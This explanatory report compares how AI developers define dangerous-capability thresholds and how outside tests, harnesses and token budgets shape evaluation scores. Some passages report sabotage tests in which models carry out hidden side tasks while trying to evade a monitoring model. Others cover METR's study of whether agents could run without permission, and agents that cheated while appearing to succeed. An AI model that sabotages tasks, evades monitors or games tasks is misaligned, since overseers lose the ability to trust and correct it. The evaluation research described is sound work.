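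The baseline matters more. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with everything freely available today, and a 5% chance with a new model. The model makes success five times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, but only a quarter more likely than it is with what is available today. OpenAI's definition uses the 2021 baseline. Anthropic's definition of CB-1 doesn't specify a baseline, so it is unclear whether help that older models already provided should count.

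The firms also keep some discretion over how they test. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category, so it might miss a model that is dangerous mainly in chemistry. It sets indicative scores in advance, but an internal advisory group then makes a judgement based on all the evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

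High and CB-1 describe nearly the same ability, so a model that far exceeds one threshold almost certainly exceeds the other. But the two firms could reach opposite conclusions about a model close to the thresholds without either making a mistake.

### Levels for cyber and AI research

The levels for cyber and AI research are further apart.

| Developer | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
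| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general goal | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | None of the weapons, misalignment or research thresholds depends on hacking skill | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the rate of AI progress |
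| Google DeepMind | The minimum ability that could lead to severe harm without mitigations | The same general definition |
| Meta | Critical if the model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Not covered |

OpenAI's High threshold for AI research is well below Anthropic's, since High requires a model to act as an assistant to each researcher, while Anthropic's threshold requires it to replace all of them. A model that falls short of High, as OpenAI reported for the GPT-5.6 family, would almost certainly fall short of Anthropic's threshold too. A model below Anthropic's threshold could still reach High, so "below the threshold" is a stronger claim from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

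OpenAI's Critical level is harder to compare with Anthropic's threshold. If the pace of progress tripled and AI automation was a plausible cause, that would meet Anthropic's condition of a doubling but not OpenAI's condition of a fivefold speed-up. However, a superhuman research agent could reach OpenAI's Critical level before progress sped up by either amount. Both firms also define their levels partly by their own staff, so the same model might count as a replacement for one research team but not for another.

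### Whether other firms have a Critical cyber level

OpenAI bases its Critical rating for Astra on benchmarks and expert-led tests. It worried that Astra might have seen some ExploitBench problems in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra exploited these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously undisclosed flaws. In the expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

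The definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system in the expert-led tests. OpenAI had to use its judgement to extrapolate from those results to "many" systems. The benchmark results also reflect the access OpenAI gives through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive cyber work, rather than the version most customers use.

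Anthropic has no obvious counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level for cyber. METR listed cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's 2025 policy covered, but a policy can cover a threat without setting a level for it. We therefore cannot infer which company's model is better at hacking from the fact that OpenAI has declared a model Critical in cyber and Anthropic has not.

The general definition of Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" is closer to OpenAI's definition of High than to its definition of Critical, despite the similar name. Google DeepMind sets these levels at the minimum ability that could raise the risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase existing risks and Critical for those that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

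Meta's critical threshold depends on whether the AI would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. If attackers could already carry out that scenario by other means, a model might meet OpenAI's definition but not Meta's. Microsoft's scale covers offensive cyber operations and runs from low to critical, so its top level at least has the same name.

### Reached, treated as reached, or not ruled out

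OpenAI at first did not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and almost four weeks later declared that Astra had reached it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the first statement was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. On August 18, between that statement and the declaration, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

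A simple way to separate such statements is to imagine that a developer's evidence puts a model's ability somewhere between a low estimate L and a high estimate U, with the threshold at T:

- Threshold reached: L ≥ T. Even the low estimate is past the threshold.
- Threshold not ruled out: U ≥ T. The model may be past the threshold or well short of it.
- Threshold ruled out: U < T. Even the high estimate falls short.

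"Not ruled out" is a much weaker claim than "reached", and it partly depends on how good the testing was. A firm that tests very little should have a wide range between L and U, so it should be able to rule out very little.

A developer can also treat a threshold as reached by way of precaution. This is a decision about safeguards, and the evidence may leave the model's true level open. If unnecessary safeguards would cost c, missing ones would cost h, and the probability that the model is past the threshold is p, precaution makes sense when

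p × h > (1 − p) × c

Two firms with identical evidence can label their models differently because one is more cautious. A firm that considers missing safeguards nine times as bad as unnecessary ones should act once the probability that its model is dangerous exceeds 10%, while a firm that considers them equally bad should wait until it exceeds 50%. If both firms put the probability at 20%, only the first would treat its model as dangerous, and the difference in labels would not show that its model is more dangerous.

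OpenAI describes a model released in February 2026 as the first it "treated as" High in cyber, but says it "assessed" later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. Readers can conclude from "treated as" only that OpenAI applied the High safeguards to the February model.

Anthropic has taken precautions while declaring a threshold not crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, its threshold at the time for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling out this capability was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI might have described a similar position as "treated as High", so a table of declared levels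 would show a yes for OpenAI and a no for Anthropic.

Some verdicts fall between these categories. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview report, the model had "likely crossed" CB-1. That is stronger than "not ruled out", but it still allows that the model may be below the threshold.

### How studies score the policies

METR checked 12 companies' policies for nine elements. Nine of the 12 policies set capability thresholds, while those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability during tests. Magic and xAI set thresholds but make no such commitment, and they rely more on numerical benchmarks than most firms do. Numerical thresholds are at least easier for outsiders to check.

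METR codes whether an element is present, so OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels both count as "thresholds". The accompanying quotations are more useful for comparing them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the policies of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a firm identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A firm that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 51%.

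Combining the developers' best practices would earn only 28% on risk analysis, the part that covers thresholds, which is the lowest such score for any part. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers acknowledge that the grading involves subjective judgement and that written commitments may not match what firms do. A higher score also does not make a firm's levels easier to translate into another firm's. Anthropic's 34% predates its 2026 rewrite, so it does not apply to the current text.

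### What changed in 2026

Stelling and colleagues warn that when firms publish no reasons for changing their policies, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable revision from a weaker commitment. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which helps because it revised its policy several times in 2026.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever competitors did. The February 24 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, so a declared threshold no longer implies the same commitment to safeguards.

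Anthropic's AI research threshold changed too. Its 2025 policy had two levels, one for automating entry-level research (AI R&D-4) and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. The July 2026 text has a single threshold, close to the old higher level, and a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A model described as below the AI research threshold can therefore be more capable now than when Anthropic was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4. In April, after readers pointed out that the text was unclear, Anthropic also clarified that doubling the rate of progress refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

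The 2025 policy's weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear devices, and the lower one did not specify catastrophic damage. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called this a clarification, but Anthropic wrote in its own log that the update "revises" the threshold to better track the threat. The new wording looks narrower in at least one respect. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team but cannot replace the scarce specialist could have met the old definition and would probably not meet the new one.

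OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dates from 2023. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the text before any model reached that level. If the rewrite changes the definition of Critical, a later model rated Critical may not have the same abilities as Astra.

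## Common tests and questionnaires set by outside bodies

Developers that define their danger levels differently can still run the same test, and their scores on it are easier to interpret than the levels they report. Government institutes, non-profits, a testing company and two of the developers have organised such exercises. The exercises differ in who wrote the tasks, who ran them and how much the developers could decide.

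### Outside benchmarks that developers run

In the simplest arrangement, an outside body writes a benchmark and each developer runs it on its own model. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, academic researchers wrote Cybench, and METR wrote RE-Bench, which consists of engineering problems from AI research. Developers have used all three in their model reports.

A benchmark from an outside body comes with fixed questions and a recommended scoring method. The developer still chooses the test conditions, decides whether to publish the score, and can leave out some of the tasks, as Anthropic did with Cybench. Using an outside benchmark prevents a developer from writing an easy test for itself, but the developer can still pick the benchmarks that suit it.

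SecureBio keeps several of its tests private, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, according to its *2025 in Review*. Private questions are harder to train on, but other researchers can't check them for mistakes.

Benchmarks wear out as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the think tank RAND, examined this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version of the theory, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

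P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. Take two models with abilities 5 and 6, and let a = 1. On an easy question (b = 0), they succeed 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so even hundreds of such questions would barely distinguish them. On a question of difficulty 5.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time.

Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Other tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risks. Two firms comparing their models in biology would therefore learn more from results on the hard questions than from total scores.

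Item response theory could also help when two firms have run different parts of the same benchmark, because it estimates each question's difficulty separately. However, it can't correct for a better harness or a bigger budget, which would look like higher ability.

### Joint tests by government institutes

An outside body can take these choices away from developers by running the test itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has held joint exercises in which institutes from several countries test the same models, mainly to improve their own testing methods.

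In the first exercise, the Network's members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. According to NIST, they documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), presented a second exercise, on testing in different languages, in Paris in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it.

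The third exercise covered AI agents, and one of its two strands was about hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. The other two were the UK's AISI and Australia. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on the 40 challenges in Cybench and 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark.

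The institutes first agreed on baseline settings. Each model had ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and could use Bash and Python to run commands and code. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. Each institute then varied one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Adding instructions to the prompt had no significant effect on success rates, and neither did removing a single tool, perhaps because Python and Bash can do many of the same things. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting, as both models had much lower success rates on Cybench than on Intercode.

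Model E did worse at high sampling temperatures, while Model F's success rate hardly changed. The institutes suspect that the difference came from other settings, which limited Model F to the more likely next tokens but let Model E sample from all of them. Two evaluators who both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore have tested under different conditions.

Running out of tokens also did not necessarily mean that a model needed a bigger budget. Model E ran out in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, compared with 19% for Model F, which often gave up early. Yet doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely improved Model E's results. It had mostly been spending its tokens on unproductive approaches.

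To estimate how the models would have done with fewer tokens, the institutes reused the completed runs:

success rate at budget B = runs that succeeded with at most B tokens / all runs

By this measure, both models were gaining little by the time they reached 1 million tokens. The calculation needs no new runs, but it assumes that a model would work the same way under a tighter limit. It also can't show what would happen with a larger budget than the institutes tried.

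Repeating the tests reduced the uncertainty in the success rates for about the first five attempts, but further attempts reduced it very little. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Reporting pass@10 instead of an average over the ten attempts would therefore change Model F's score on more than half of the tasks.

These findings may not apply to stronger models. When a model fails almost every task, as these two did on Cybench, a better prompt or tool is unlikely to make a measurable difference. AISI later found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, which suggests that 2.5 million tokens was plenty for Models E and F but is too few for the best models of 2026.

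Singapore led the other strand, which tested whether two models would commit fraud or leak private information while working as agents in nine languages. Singapore ran the tests, and participants from the other countries helped grade the transcripts. This strand was about behaviour more than ability, but its scoring rules are relevant to any shared test. A model passed if it refused a malicious request, but failed if it refused a harmless request that contained a hidden malicious instruction. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first kind of task and zero on the second, so Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a separate pass rate for each.

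Nobody can use the exercise to compare developers, because the report omits the models' names. The institutes stated that test results and model capabilities were not their main focus.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Both firms have since released newer models.

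Each firm chose its own tests and also ran them on its own models for comparison. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could complete its tests. Most of the tests concerned behaviour, such as whether a model flatters users, reveals a secret it should keep, or helps with a crime when asked. The exchange is therefore more useful here as an example of a procedure than as a source of dangerous-capability estimates.

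Neither firm claimed the results allowed a precise comparison. Both noted that they knew their own models better and had more access to them, and the details of the tests support their caution.

Anthropic used a simple text-only harness that it had built for Claude. OpenAI's models had to write their tool calls into the conversation instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. Anthropic had to leave out o3-pro because it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's software best supports.

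The harness was a bigger problem in SHADE-Arena, the part of Anthropic's testing that came closest to measuring a dangerous capability. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing the side task. Anthropic's models succeeded at this sabotage considerably more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own harness, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. This could have hurt o3 and o4-mini in particular, since they reason at every turn.

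Anthropic partly corrected for this by looking at a ratio:

relative sabotage ability = success rate on harmful side tasks / success rate on ordinary main tasks

Suppose a model completes 80% of the main tasks and 40% of the side tasks in a good harness, and a poor harness halves both rates. The ratio of side-task to main-task completion is 0.5 in both harnesses. After Anthropic adjusted for general ability in this way, o3 was less effective at sabotage than expected and o4-mini was more effective. The adjustment is reliable only if a poor harness lowers both rates by the same proportion. It may not, because hiding a side task from a monitor probably takes more planning than completing a main task.

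One of OpenAI's tests put its own models at a disadvantage. Human testers had developed conversations to get those models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI had expected because the testers had not been looking for Claude's weaknesses. In another OpenAI test, on jailbreaks, Claude performed as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

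Anthropic's choice of harness and OpenAI's choice of conversations both raised Claude's scores. A higher score meant a more dangerous model in the sabotage test but a safer one in the conversation test. Readers can't assume that a firm's tests always favour its own models, or that a bias towards a model makes it look safer.

After the exchange, OpenAI wanted more standardised test software and thought that bodies such as AISI and CAISI could be especially useful for this. Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much coordination, and argued that publishing tests for others to use might scale better. Publishing a test lets more people run it, but whoever runs it then chooses the harness and budget.

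### Thirty models on one chemistry test

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, comes closer to a common test of dangerous capability. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI developed it with the US government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale itself then ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark, so the developers did not decide how to present the questions.

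The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic and their answers could be used for good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale has kept the questions private.

Models generally answered about 50% of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale did not find that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although it had expected this.

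The size of the benchmark makes a comparison more reliable. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error from chance is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points on DualChem's 600 questions but more than 15 on Cybench's 40 challenges, with one attempt at each. The 17-point gap between a typical model and the best on DualChem is therefore too large to attribute to chance. But many of the 30 models compared probably scored within a few points of each other, so their order would be weak evidence of which is more capable.

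FedScoop does not report scores for named models or specify the harness, budget or safeguards, so a low score could reflect refusals as well as weak chemistry skills.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The exercises discussed so far in this section tested public models or left the testing to the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that went further inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop.

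All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. They also provided private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own evaluations, prepared a private report for each company, and asked each one which private information METR could disclose. It then wrote a single public report about the industry.

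The exercise assessed companies rather than individual model releases, and METR looked at all four companies' best models over the same few weeks. This helps with comparison, because model reports come out months apart and usually leave out models still used only internally.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR based its view of the agents' abilities on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR made with the research group Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. They can now complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks.

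METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an opponent would act. On some long tasks, agents appeared to succeed but had cheated. METR also considered how the companies used agents in practice, so it didn't base its conclusions on benchmark scores alone.

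#### What the companies could control

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. However, the companies could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It stated that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions.

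Each company could also withdraw without outsiders knowing, at any point before it approved the release of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether only four companies started the exercise or others withdrew. If companies with worrying results were more likely to withdraw, the public report would make the industry look safer than it is.

METR "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. For example, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

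The lack of a ranking is frustrating for anyone who wants to compare the companies, since METR may be the only outside body to have seen internal models from all four at the same time. But a ranking might have prevented the exercise. A company that expected to come last would have had a good reason to refuse, and once it left, the company that then expected to come last would have had the same reason. The public can normally hold a refusal against a company, but not if the company withdraws in secret.

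METR also had more detailed evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had initiated, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring systems from inside the company, and METR included the findings in its report. If METR had wanted to rank the companies on monitoring, it would have had to account for this difference.

#### After the pilot

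METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. On November 5 it published an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic, but this was not a repeat of the pilot because it covered only one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

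Anthropic's growth-rate estimate uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and includes unreleased models. Another firm's growth rate would be comparable only if it came from the same index and included unreleased models. If it covered only released models, the firm could appear to be progressing more slowly just because its latest work was not public.

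Redaction was a bigger issue this time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR acknowledging that the public version omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration. METR's conclusions may still be correct, but outsiders can't check all of the reasoning behind them and would find it hard to apply it to another company.

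### The Future of Life Institute's survey

A questionnaire is much easier to arrange than access to internal models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a 35-question survey that the institute sent to nine companies in April 2026. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing and six are about external safety testing before a model's release. Others cover companies' safety practices and internal use of models. The survey is mostly about what companies do, and it does not include a common test for them to run.

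Some questions come with a fixed set of answers. In one that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), companies select all the safeguards they require before using a model widely among their own staff. This makes the answers easy to compare, but two companies can choose the same option and have safeguards of very different strength.

Companies can also give explanations in their own words. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no models at its Critical level, but Astra has since made that answer out of date. Any comparison of survey answers has to account for when each company gave them.

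Company participation in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index survey has varied. The institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that three of seven companies responded for the July 2025 edition: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Fortune (2025) reported responses from five of eight companies that December. For the July 2026 edition, five of nine responded: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had responded for every earlier edition.

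The Future of Life Institute passes the answers to a panel of experts, along with public evidence such as model reports and news coverage. The experts grade each company in up to six areas, decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and give reasons for their grades. The institute then averages the grades. In the area that covers dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in 2026, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while the other four companies failed.

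These grades reflect how well a company tests and how open it is about its testing. A company with a dangerous model could earn a high grade by testing it thoroughly, and one with a weak model could fail because it published nothing. FLI concedes that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. It also can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

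The 2026 survey asks companies to describe their relationship with each outside evaluator, including financial ties, governance ties and any commercial dependence. This would help readers interpret other results, because two companies may both report external testing when one hired a close business partner and the other gave access to a body with no stake in the result.

### The exercises side by side

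Developers took part in these exercises voluntarily, or the evaluators used models that were already available. No binding rules required developers to run a regulator's scenario on their own models, the way banks must in supervisors' stress tests.

| Exercise | Who set the tasks or questions | Who ran or answered them | What was fixed | What developers could choose | What was published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
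| Outside benchmarks, such as Cybench | Non-profits and academics | Each developer | Questions and a recommended scoring method | Version, harness, budget, safeguards and whether to report | Scores in model reports, often with few details |
| International Network, third exercise, cyber strand | The institutes, using existing benchmarks | AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia | A common baseline, with one setting varied at a time | Nothing | Methods and results, without model names |
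| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange | Each firm | Each firm, on the other's models and its own | The firm's own tests, with small adjustments | Which tests to run and which models to include | Two parallel reports with named models |
| DualChem | Scale AI and CAISSI | Scale AI | 600 private questions | No choices reported | Overall results in the press |
| METR's pilot | METR | METR, on internal models | The period, and the kinds of access and information | Redactions and whether to leave silently | One industry report, with private reports for the companies |
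| Future of Life Institute's survey | Future of Life Institute | Each company | 35 questions, some with set answers | Whether to respond and what to disclose | Full responses and expert grades |

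## How test conditions change a score

Outside exercises can give every model the same questions, but a score also depends on conditions such as the harness, the budget and the scoring rule. Several research teams have varied these conditions while keeping the model the same, and found effects ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to about 80 points.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its results show a harness's effect unusually clearly, though it doesn't test a dangerous capability. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses and published both sets of results in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

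The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories (compaction) instead of dropping parts of them. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

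| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
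| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

Astra's best score was 37 points higher in OpenAI's Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. At equal reasoning effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low setting, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for the harness, even for this one model. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

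OpenAI had already identified a likely cause when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. The problem also occurs outside puzzle games. Anthropic's harness had a similar fault when the company tested OpenAI's models for sabotage in 2025.

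News coverage of Astra's launch often compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Using the same harness for both models reduces the gap from 92 points to about 55. The other 37 points come from Astra's better harness. Astra is still far ahead, but a smaller lead could easily have disappeared when both models used the same harness.

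#### Which score to use

ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models because it gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its products. OpenAI stands to benefit from this recommendation, but ARC Prize's runs support its claim that settings affect scores.

The best-effort score is more useful for judging danger, since OpenAI offers retained reasoning and compaction to all its customers, including any who want to misuse the model. The 62.7% score was well below the limit of Astra's ability.

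Ranking companies is harder, because best-effort scores are comparable only if each company's model is tested with equally good effort. In the Standard harness, Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 62.7% to 30.16%. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the harness it makes, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether it used the same games as ARC Prize. If it did, the two models would score about the same under best-effort testing, despite being more than 30 points apart under a fixed protocol, and both would be too close to 100% to tell which is better.

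Testers aiming for best effort also have no natural point at which to stop improving the harness. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers, planners and other small tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools. ARC Prize now plans to publish Standard and Provider Adapter scores with clear labels. Developers could likewise report two labeled scores for dangerous-capability tests, one from a shared harness and one from their own.

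### Larger token budgets

A good harness lets a model make use of a large budget. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with a budget of 10 to 50 million tokens.

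AISI found that success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. It gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost only about $10 and none cost more than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

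AISI and Irregular acknowledged that their samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. They also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The finding that more tokens help is more reliable than any single point on their curves.

Time horizons are even more sensitive to the token budget. For the best models AISI tested, the length of cyber task they completed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If one evaluator published the first figure and another the second, readers could easily conclude that the second evaluator's model was seven times as capable.

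Longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a high time horizon depends on those tasks.

#### Where extra tokens make little difference

The inference budget affects scores much less on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in the same simple harness, and compared scores at the budgets evaluators usually allow with scores at larger ones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

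| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
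| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet giving models hundreds of times more tokens barely changed their scores. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. If so, mismatched budgets should distort comparisons of hacking ability more than comparisons of answers to biology questions.

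Gains also varied widely between models. The average gain on FrontierMath was 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0, so no one could use the average to correct a particular model's score.

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether a score was still rising when the tokens ran out. If y(B) is the score at budget B, the rate of improvement at the limit is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

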